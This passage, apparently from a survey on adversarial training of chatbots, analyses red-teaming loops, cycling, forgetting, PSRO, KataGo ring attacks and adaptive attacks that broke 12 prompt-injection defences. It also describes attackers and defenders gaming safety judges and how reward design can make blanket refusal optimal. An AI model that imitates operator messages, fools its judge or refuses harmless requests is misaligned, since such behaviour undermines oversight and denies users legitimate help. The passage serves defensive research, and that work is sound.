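The loop measures a failure rate of 4.2%. The same defender would fail 27% of the time if it faced equal numbers of each kind of attack. An outsider who knows about the third kind has a 60% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

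Collecting more attacks only makes the 4.2% estimate more precise. The measured rate can also fall without any change in the defender. If the attacker's output becomes less varied, so that the three kinds of attack make up 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% of it, the measured rate drops to 2.2%, even though the third kind still works 60% of the time.

Freezing the defender while the attacker keeps learning would expose the problem. Under the earlier selection rule, where each kind of attack makes up the same share of the next round as it did of the current round's successes, the measured success rate rises from 4.2% to 18%, 38% and 50% over three rounds. But this test can't reveal a weakness to a kind of attack that the attacker never writes, so finding one requires a different attacker.

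### When one fix undoes another

A defender can also lose protection it once had. The table shows how often three hypothetical versions of a chatbot fail. Each version was trained against one kind of attack.

| Version trained against | Role play | False authority | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| False authority | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Translation | 90% | 30% | 0% |

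Cycling occurs when retraining a defender against new attacks makes it vulnerable to an earlier one again. For example, an attacker starts with role play, and retraining the defender brings the attack's success rate to zero. The attacker switches to false authority, which now works 90% of the time, and then to translation once retraining has stopped that too. After the developers fix translation, role play works again and the sequence repeats. After each round, the new defender completely beats the latest attacker, but some other kind of attack still succeeds 90% of the time.

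Forgetting can also produce this pattern. The model could have kept both fixes, but training only on new attacks overwrote the old one. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports a clear case in wind-farm control, where training alternated between the controllers and an adversary that falsified their sensor readings. The controller from iteration 6 had forgotten how to operate with sensor errors generated by a fixed procedure, and the one from iteration 9 had forgotten how to operate with no errors at all.

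Yu and colleagues define forgetting with a formula. Let $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ be the attacks that beat the defender at step $t_0$, and let $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ be the chance that attack $x$ works at a later step $t$. Then

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

A positive $F$ means that the current defender is more vulnerable to these attacks than the old one was. But $F$ can miss forgetting. Suppose an attack worked 80% of the time against the old defender, retraining cut that to 10%, and later training let it climb back to 80%. $F$ would be zero, even though the defender had lost all the protection it gained from retraining. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since $t_0$ would detect this loss.

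### Playing against the whole history

Fictitious play, a learning rule from game theory, is one way to address cycling. Each side responds to the average of all the opponent's moves so far, not just the latest one.

In the chatbot example, suppose the history contains role play and false authority in equal parts. The version trained against false authority does best, failing on 15% of this mixture. The attacker responds to the two versions used so far with translation, which works in 60% of conversations when the two are used equally often. The history now contains all three kinds of attack equally, and every version fails on 40% of it. If the developers add the third version and pick one of the three at random for each conversation, no kind of attack succeeds more than 40% of the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and no other way of mixing the versions guarantees a lower figure.

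In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium. But this guarantee applies to the average of all the versions, and the last version may still fail 90% of the time against some attack. Developers normally release one model rather than choosing randomly among old versions. However, a single network may be able to combine fixes that the three versions in the example can't.

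Keeping old attacks in the training data gives the defender's half of fictitious play, approximately. If the attack set holds equally many attacks from each of $t$ rounds, training on all of it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{round } k}\big[L(\theta,x,r^*)\big]$$

which is the average loss against all past attackers. There are three main differences:

- The set contains a limited sample of each attacker's messages, usually only the successful ones, and an old attacker might have written others.
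- The attacker still trains only against the newest defender, whereas in fictitious play it would face the average of the old ones.
- Retraining finds a better response to the history, but not necessarily the best one.

A defender may also fail against attacks that were deleted from its training archive. DACE estimates the threat from a stored attack as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, where $s$ and $f$ count its recent successes and failures. A new attack starts with one success, so its estimate is 67%. Both counts shrink by 10% each round so that old evidence fades. DACE deletes an attack when its estimate is below 45% and its counts add up to more than 2. If each replay adds one to a count, two or three refusals in a row are enough to delete a new attack. This keeps the archive small, but it removes attacks that the defender has just learned to resist and could later forget.

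### A pool of attackers and defenders

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalized fictitious play into an algorithm called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. For an attacker and a defender, it works like this:

1. Start with a small pool of attackers and a small pool of defenders.
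2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the results in a table.
3. Use the table to give each member of each pool a weight.
4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn according to their weights, and a new defender against attackers drawn in the same way.
5. Add both to the pools and go back to step 2.

The choice of weights determines the method. PSRO becomes the simple loop that cycled in the example if all the weight is on the newest opponent, and fictitious play if the weights are equal. If the weights come from the equilibrium of the table, it becomes an older algorithm called double oracle, which is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if each new player is a best response. Double oracle may have to add every possible strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. There are far too many possible strategies to list when the players write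 text, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so in practice a good result shows only that the defenders handle the attackers in the pool. The theorem from Liu and colleagues covers every prompt only because its attacker may send any prompt.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how badly agents overfit to the opponents they train with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in several separate runs that differed only in their random choices, then exchanged partners between runs. On one map, the pairs' combined score fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%, and on two others it fell by 63% and 72%. A parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. Combined scores measure how well agents play with unfamiliar partners, which is different from how well they resist an attack. In a small poker game that tested resistance more directly, a version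 of fictitious play ended up harder to exploit than the PSRO methods, but the PSRO methods won more against a fixed set of opponents.

They warn that a player trained only against equilibrium strategies may do badly in situations those strategies never reach. To prevent this, they give every member of the pool a minimum weight. In dialogue, that would mean keeping a few examples of even the weakest old attacks.

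*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied these ideas to dialogue, using Nash solvers and fictitious play to weight a population of attacking models. It also measured the variety of the attacks, which matters because better weights can't make up for a kind of attack that no model in the population produces.

The SEAS results show the limits of reweighting. Diao and colleagues paired attackers with defenders, which produced the kind of table that PSRO uses. The newest attacker and the newest defender each did best against every opponent, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on that pair, with attacks succeeding 74% of the time. There was no cycle to break, and no defender in the pool could handle the newest attacker.

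### Nine rounds in Go

Go allows a cleaner test of the loop than dialogue does. The rules decide who has won, so there is no judge to make mistakes. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and the defender can't protect itself by refusing to play. Go programs also play far better than people on average, so general weakness at the game doesn't explain a defender's losses.

Researchers found an attack that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not detect the danger. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and novices can easily learn to defend against the trick.

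In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of training to remove this weakness. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. In the table, visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

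| Attacker against KataGo after nine rounds | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers from earlier rounds | 16 or more | low single digits |
| The loop's attacker, trained once more | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The fresh attacker started from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it never played the intermediate defenders. It still found another version of the ring attack. All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings too, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend against, but KataGo did not learn a defence that covered all of them. A count of attack types would have counted them all as one type. BERT had a similar problem in Adversarial NLI, where training on two rounds of attacks helped it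 little against the third.

KataGo's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, and this replay worked, since the final version beat all the earlier attackers. So neither cycling nor forgetting explains why the defence didn't extend to new variants.

The training did make KataGo harder to attack. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker's win rate stopped rising at 4%, whereas the original attack had transferred easily to that level of search. When KataGo searched more, the loop's own attacker was the stronger opponent, so a test with only fresh attackers would have missed the worst result at 65,536 visits.

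Tseng and colleagues report that the fresh attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The defender's total evidently includes teaching KataGo to play Go in the first place, because the attack phases of the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defence phases. Since training against a known attack took much less computation than producing one, they suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks, or using PSRO.

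Two other defences failed. KataGo's developer had mixed hand-written examples of the ring attack into its training, and the resulting versions never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another new attacker won 56% at 65,536 visits with a larger ring. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker.

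As in Go, a chatbot might withstand every attacker in its training history and still fail against a slight variation. But the win rates from Go are weak evidence about chatbots. A Go attacker has to keep its advantage through a whole game and needs hundreds of processor-days of training, while a person can invent a new jailbreak in an afternoon and may need it to work only once. Tseng's attackers could also run KataGo's network while planning their moves, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial chatbot. Chatbot developers can add filters or block suspicious accounts, but they also have to avoid refusing harmless requests, a constraint with no equivalent in Go.

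### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test on language models. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work and adapted it. The methods included an attacker trained by GRPO, a search in which a language model kept modifying the most promising attacks, and a gradient-based attack. The group also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

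| Defence | Approach | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions or markings | above 95% |
| RPO | Automatically optimized instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | above 90% |
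| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector trained against adaptive attacks | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Second run to expose injected instructions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that the fixed prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Against the defences that had trained on attacks, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded mostly by imitating messages from the system's operator.

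These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary outsiders would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computation and sometimes let the attacker see a filter's confidence score. The defences also faced different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. But the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the results.

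The study is strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks. It is weaker evidence against the loop itself, because Nasr and colleagues place Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign among defences trained on existing attacks. They point out that in image recognition, the training that worked searched for new attacks as it went along, and protected only against the space of attacks it searched. Among the 12 defences, the closest to the loop is Data Sentinel, whose developers trained a detector to withstand an adapting attacker. It failed too, but it is a detector for one kind of prompt injection, not a chatbot trained over many rounds.

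On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. A scenario counted as a human success if anyone in the contest broke it, so the 100% doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search.

Later work supports the same conclusion, with a lower success rate. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write prompt injections that don't disrupt the user's own task. The attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, while template-based attacks failed completely. Nasr's search reached 96%, so a new attacker's success rate is also only a lower bound on the worst case.

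### The case for broader attackers

Supporters of the loop can reply that these failures are a reason to build better attackers, not to abandon adversarial training. Some good evidence supports this. Besides the PAIR and GCG tests described earlier, Paulus and colleagues attacked their AdvGame defender with its own trained attacker and with TAP, which, like PAIR, uses a language model to write and revise readable attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent on Qwen2.5 7B.

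| Defender | AdvGame's own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| AdvGame | 11.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

Neither PAIR nor TAP did better than AdvGame's own attacker, so in this case the figure from the training loop did not understate the defender's weakness to other readable attacks. GCG did do better, as we would expect from the coverage example, because its often unreadable strings were outside AdvGame's training.

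Wallace and colleagues similarly found that defenders that had faced GPT-Red's trained attackers improved fastest and finished best on held-out tests. *EvoDefense* (2026) reports that adding TAP to the two attack methods already in training lowered attack success on all three models tested. Some of that gain would be expected if the test also included TAP attacks.

So broader attackers seem to produce broader defences, but researchers disagree about how far that goes. In Go, nine rounds covered only part of a single class of attack, though Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might cover it fully. Language has many more classes of attack, and nobody has a list of them. Paulus and colleagues also tested AdvGame with PAIR, TAP and GCG, which are general-purpose methods, and did not design them around its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests are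 too easy. An attacker built to beat AdvGame could succeed considerably more often.

### Testing the finished defender

A sound test starts by freezing the defender, together with any filters that users will face. It then needs several kinds of evidence.

1. **Fresh attackers.** The developers train several new attackers against the frozen system, using different methods and starting points, and also give the loop's own attacker more training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows why one attacker isn't enough. In simulated control tasks, the attacker settings that worked best against one defence were rarely the best against another, so each defender faced more than 2,000 trained attackers. Average scores ranked a defender with catastrophic failures above one with none. The developers should therefore report the worst result, along with the computation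 and number of attempts behind it.
2. **Several turns.** Attackers should see the defender's answers and be able to change their approach. When Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, counted only the attacker's first turn, attacks on language-model agents succeeded 0–1% of the time, which would have looked like near-perfect safety.
3. **Human attackers.** People should know how the defence works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. A result such as "nobody broke it" means little without the number of people, their experience and the hours they spent.
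4. **Old attacks.** Attacks from every round, including those deleted from the training data, should go to the defender again, several times each because its answers vary. This detects forgetting. It can't show resistance to anything new.
5. **Harmless requests.** The test needs both ordinary and borderline requests, with the same requests given to the model before adversarial training, to show how much over-refusal the training added.

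If an attacker that the defender did not train with fails in all 300 of its attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1%, assuming the attempts were independent. That limit applies only to this attacker's mixture of attacks. If some attacks do succeed and the developers train on them, they need to test the new defender with attackers other than the ones who found those attacks.

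## When the judge is wrong or the model grades itself

Training and testing both depend on the judge. A judge with a small, constant error rate does little damage in the first rounds but much more later, because real failures become rare while there are still many safe answers that the judge can mistake for failures.

### Label errors in a loop that works

Suppose the attacker writes 1,000 attacks per round, and the judge flags every real failure but also wrongly flags 3% of the safe answers. Every attack that led to a flagged answer joins the attack set.

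| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | Safe answers flagged | Mislabelled share of kept attacks | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 10% | 100 | 27 | 21% | 13% |
| 5% | 50 | 29 | 36% | 8% |
| 2% | 20 | 29 | 60% | 5% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. The reported success rate can't fall below 3%, even if the defender stops failing altogether.

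In general, let $f$ be the true failure rate, $\alpha$ the share of safe answers that the judge flags, and $\beta$ the share of real failures that it misses. Then

$$\text{mislabelled share} = \frac{\alpha(1-f)}{\alpha(1-f) + (1-\beta)f}$$

The denominator is the reported success rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-turn attacks, uses it to estimate how far judge errors distort its results. On 279 answers that people had also labelled, its judge wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 safe ones (9.6%) and missed 18 of the 122 violations (14.8%). At those error rates, 21% of the kept attacks in the example would be mislabelled if the true failure rate were 30%, and 85% if it were 2%.

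Solving the same formula for the true failure rate gives $(\text{reported rate}-\alpha)/(1-\alpha-\beta)$. This works well when attacks usually succeed, and *ATTCK-R* estimates a true rate of 68–73%. It works badly against a strong defender, where a reported rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of about 3%. An estimate of $\alpha$ from 157 answers could easily be off by several points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 8%.

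When the judge wrongly labels a response as a failure, the damage depends on what the defender did. If it refused a harmful request, training it to refuse again wastes a little effort. If it answered a harmless request, or declined a harmful one by offering safe information, the new training pair teaches it to replace a good response with a refusal. When the judge misses a real failure, the attack set omits an attack that works, and reinforcement learning also rewards the defender for a harmful answer.

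As the true failure rate falls, checking the kept attacks by hand becomes more necessary but takes less work. At a true failure rate of 2%, the judge in the example flags only 49 of 1,000 attacks, which one person could read in an afternoon. Human verifiers did this check in Adversarial NLI, and from round 2 on they confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Finding missed failures takes more work, because people have to read a sample of the answers that the judge passed.

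### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

The judge's errors discussed so far have been random. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts makes those errors systematic, because it earns the same reward for misleading the judge as for beating the defender.

Suppose 1% of the attacker's messages mislead the judge into flagging half of the answers to them, all of which are safe, while the judge flags 4.9% of the answers to everything else. Under the earlier selection rule, the misleading messages grow to 9% of the total after one round, 51% after two and 91% after three. Retraining has no weakness to remove here because the answers are already safe. The defender can only stop these attacks from being counted as successes by replacing safe answers with ones the judge does not flag, probably refusals.

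*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors in evaluations and found that language-model judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip when they assessed answers to attacks. It also found that much of the reported success of some popular attacks came from judges flagging safe answers as harmful. One of these attacks, Best-of-N, tries many variations of a request and needs only one to work. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would report at least one success in about 95% of runs of 100 attempts, even if the model answered every attempt safely.

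The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures. In the last row of the example, this turns 4.9% back into 2%. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed.

Judges of correctness can be even easier to mislead. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon. The study did not test safety judges, but a model trained against a judge with this kind of flaw would have an easy way to earn reward.

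The defender can exploit the judge too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised the share of harmful ones that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate changes to the answers led some judges to pass every harmful one as safe. A defender in training could drift towards such a style without anyone intending it, but the paper's experiments don't show how often this happens.

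The problem seems to vary between training loops. DACE's defender improved much more according to the judge used in its training than according to two other judges, but Yu and colleagues' figures for Self-RedTeam, the self-play method with one shared model, show no such gap.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the gains from their method, Self-RedTeam, aren't just a product of the judge used in training. They trained one version with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it scored better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures even though WildGuard did the scoring. Results against PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming also improved when scored by separate judges. Their third argument, that several benchmarks come with their own labels, is weaker because those labels only establish whether a request is harmful, and a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused it.

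Two simple safeguards are to give no reward for invalid attacks, as Wallace and colleagues do with GPT-Red, and to evaluate the defender with a judge that was not used in training.

### Winning by refusing everything

Even with a perfect judge, a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks can earn the maximum reward by refusing every request.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a forbidden request. The attacker's reward is $(\text{score}-1)/4$, and the defender's is 1 minus that. The paper argues that this zero-sum form prevents degenerate solutions in which both sides improve at once. But a defender that always refuses would still get the maximum reward.

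The usual fix is to include harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do in AdvGRPO. In Self-RedTeam, half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker disguises half of those, so the defender can't treat every strange-looking message as an attack.

The size of the second reward determines how cautious the defender should be. In Self-RedTeam, $h$ is the reward for a harmless response and $f$ is the reward for refusing only when appropriate. Suppose the defender thinks a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, and that it can only refuse or answer in full. Its expected rewards are

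$$\text{refuse: } h + (2p-1)f, \qquad \text{answer: } (1-2p)(h+f)$$

so refusing pays better when

$$p > \frac{f}{h+2f}$$

With equal rewards, the defender should refuse any request it considers more than one-third likely to be harmful. With $f=0$, it should refuse whenever it has any doubt that a request is harmless. Over-refusal can therefore be optimal under the reward. If the attacker makes harmless requests look more dangerous, some of them will cross the threshold unless the defender also gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

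*CHASE* (2026) leaves out harmless requests. Its defender trains on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 attacks that have beaten the base model, with a bonus for well-reasoned refusals. *CHASE* argues that harmless requests would provide almost no training signal because the base model already answers them well. It also argues that the base model's frozen parameters preserve its helpfulness, since training changes only a small add-on. But the add-on affects every answer, including those to harmless requests. Harmless requests would also start providing a signal as soon as the defender began to refuse some of them, which is when developers would need it.

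Measuring over-refusal takes more than one test. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of harmless requests that versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered on two benchmarks. The requests in XSTest are plain but contain alarming words, while those in WildJailbreak are written to look like jailbreaks. LLM-LAT, a rival method, trains the model against disturbances to its internal activity instead of written attacks.

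| Training | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 98.4 |
| Defender only | 98.4 | 95.2 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 98.5 | 52.8 |
| Self-play | 96.7 | 85.2 |
| Self-play, plus own earlier answers | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| LLM-LAT | 0.4 | 82.4 |

Self-play without hidden reasoning refuses or fails to answer almost half of the disguised harmless requests, even though it is the least over-cautious version on XSTest. LLM-LAT does far worse on plain harmless requests. Over-refusal was also more severe when the model had more to learn. A version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed answered 99.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests before self-play and 80.6% after training with the final method.

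### The objection to playing against oneself

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the equilibria of Self-RedTeam's game include useless defenders, and that a model that attacks and defends with the same weights doesn't put enough pressure on itself.

The first argument starts from the game in Liu's safety theorem, where an unsafe response earns $-1$ and a refusal earns 0. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no safe response earns more than 0. A defender that refuses everything can't do better by changing its policy, and the attacker can't push the defender's reward below 0, so the pair is in equilibrium. An ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, rejects malicious requests and answers all others helpfully. It is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn 0 because the attacker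 never sends the harmless requests on which they differ. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether the defender is useful.

This is a sound objection to relying on the theorem, but a weaker one to the training method. In practice, some requests are harmless, so a defender that refused everything would lose the reward for answering them and could improve by changing its policy. Liu and colleagues describe these requests as critical for preventing blanket refusal.

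Not every additional reward would have this effect. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies attacks spread over several messages, where a reward only at the end gives little guidance. It proves that developers can add a reward at each turn without changing the equilibria if that reward is the change in a potential, a score for the state of the conversation. The intermediate scores then cancel over the whole conversation. For the same reason, such rewards can't remove an existing refuse-everything equilibrium, and removing it takes a reward that changes the game itself.

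The second argument concerns shared weights. Let $y_A$ be an attack, $y_D$ the response, $r$ the defender's reward and $\pi_\theta$ the one model that writes both. Self-play changes the parameters in the direction

$$r\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big]$$

averaged over many games. After a successful defence, $r$ is positive, so the safe response becomes more likely and the attack less likely. After a successful attack, the attack becomes more likely and the harmful response less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes collide in the shared parameters. The model becomes self-consistent, meaning that it stops writing attacks it can withstand without finding stronger ones, and both roles settle into a mediocre middle ground.

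Attackers with their own weights also learn to avoid attacks that fail, so that part of the argument isn't specific to sharing. To isolate what is, call the two averaged parts of the update $g_D$, from the defender's words, and $g_A$, from the attacker's. A small defender step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's expected reward by about

$$\eta\,\big(\langle g_A, g_D\rangle - \lVert g_D\rVert^2\big)$$

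The second term is the normal effect of facing a better defender, and it is there with separate models too. The first exists only when the roles share parameters. If it is negative, learning to defend also makes the model worse at writing attacks. (The paper's own version uses the gradients of the two complete objectives. In a zero-sum game these always point in opposite directions, so they could never align in the way the paper describes.)

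The algebra doesn't show how large the interference is. *Reflections and Fragments* measured the conflict between the two roles' gradients and found it statistically significant but very small with shared weights. It found no conflict with separate add-ons, which the design guarantees.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the base model and trains a separate adapter for each role with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large matrix of parameters unchanged and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, which have far fewer values to train. In the largest model, each adapter adds up to 250 million parameters, about 2% of the total. ABS uses the same reward, judge and source of requests as Self-RedTeam.

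The table gives their results in percent for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The first four columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 |
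| 3B, ABS | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 |
| 7B, original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 |
| 7B, ABS | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 |
| 14B, original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 |
| 14B, ABS | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 |

ABS is clearly better on the smallest model, where it also preserved reasoning ability (73.8% on average, against 67.1% for Self-RedTeam and 74.5% for the original model). On the 7B model the two methods are about equal, and on the 14B model Self-RedTeam does better on three of the four sets of attacks. Self-RedTeam's disadvantage disappears with size, which suggests that shared weights are not a fundamental obstacle. The paper also claims that the 7B ABS model answers more of XSTest's harmless requests than the original model (91.5% against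 91.2%), but its main results give 88.4% for ABS.

The two groups disagree about how well Self-RedTeam works. Liu and colleagues report that it cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 86.6% to 53.9% for the 3B model, a far larger drop than the one in the table. The difference may come from the test set-up or the trained models, but it leaves the size of ABS's advantage uncertain.

The claim that separate weights produce a stronger attacker has better support. Against the same untrained defenders, ABS's attackers succeeded on 35% of 100 harmful requests with the 3B model and 24% with the 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, ABS's succeeded 17% of the time with the 3B model and 18% with the 7B model, compared with 6% at both sizes for Self-RedTeam's. ABS's attacks were no more varied in meaning overall, but they were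 mostly longer, averaging 233 tokens on the 3B model compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam's.

These comparisons vary both whether the roles are separate and how much of the model is trained, since Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model and ABS trains only small adapters. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the difference comes from separating them. ABS can also be unstable, and some runs ended with a model that wrote strings of exclamation marks.

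### The case for one model

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for sharing weights. A second model would double the memory needed or require repeatedly moving parameters in and out of memory. They also expect a model that attacks itself to find its own blind spots, whereas a separate attacker may cause the defender to overfit to that attacker's typical attacks. ABS largely avoids the memory problem because adapters are small. The second reason is still a hypothesis, because the comparison with ABS doesn't test it.

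Their strongest reply is that the defender improved against attack methods not used in training, which would be hard to explain if the attacker had put no pressure on it. They acknowledge that one role can affect the other. In a sample of messages from the Llama 3.1 8B attacker, 25% were refusals to write an attack, apparently because its safety training carried over. The three Qwen models refused at most 0.11% of the time. Llama's defender still improved, but an attacker that refuses a quarter of its tasks provides less training. La Malfa and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so they did not examine Llama, the family with the clearest sign of interference.

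Even when the attacker and defender have separate weights, the attacker can narrow its range of attacks and the defender can forget what it has learned, which is why Yu and colleagues developed DACE. But if the two share weights, the released defender can also write attacks on request, as Paulus and colleagues pointed out. To reduce this danger, Liu and colleagues recommend instructions that block the attacker's known prompts, classifiers that monitor the output, and restricted access to the trained models. With ABS, developers can release the model with only the defender's adapter.

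*Position* (2026) argues for self-consistency as a training goal, using the term in a more favourable sense. In one of its proposals, a model receives a rule and earns a reward for writing a prompt that makes it break that rule. This rewards accurate knowledge of its own weaknesses. But the reward covers only the search for attacks, and a model could also earn it by becoming easier to break, so the developers would still need to train a defence.

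### Comparison with model collapse

Training models on their own output also resembles model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one and found that the models gradually lost information about the real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case, total collapse, as a model giving all its probability to a single output.

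A rare kind of text can disappear by chance alone. Suppose each generation copies the proportions in 100 random texts from its predecessor. A kind with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in those 100 texts, and if it doesn't appear, no later generation can bring it back. In the selection example for attackers, by contrast, one kind grew because it succeeded more often.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add synthetic data to the original data rather than replace the original. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that the accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds, from earlier work, that stability also depends on how good the first model is, what share of real data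 remains and how the amount of training data changes.

Some of these assumptions hold in an attack loop. An attacker that imitates its own successful messages learns from its own output, and it tends not to recover kinds of attack that it stops writing. Defenders often train on their own answers too, as in MART.

The judge filters the output by adding outside information about which attacks worked, so the assumption of unfiltered output does not hold. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses such filtering in linear regression and proves that retraining on filtered data can improve the model in the short term, depending on the amount of data and the filter's strictness and bias. But an attack loop's filter is deliberately biased, since it keeps only successes, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection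 can speed up collapse. If the judge also makes the same mistake in every round, more rounds won't average it out.

Attacks also have no fixed original distribution to preserve. Developers want the attacker to change as the defender does, and old human-written attacks may no longer work. A good answer to a harmless request, however, usually remains good, so harmless requests are the best place to apply Gerstgrasser's remedy. Liu's use of 30,000 saved answers is similar, but the model wrote those answers before adversarial training, so they are still synthetic and preserve the original model's behaviour, including its faults.

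The choice of which original data to keep matters for the attacker. Tava's attackers received harmful requests from an outside collection in every iteration, but their tactics still narrowed. The collection kept the goals varied but contained no examples of different ways to attack. Mixing in many kinds of old attacks would be closer to the remedy that worked for model collapse.

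## The loop in production at Google and OpenAI

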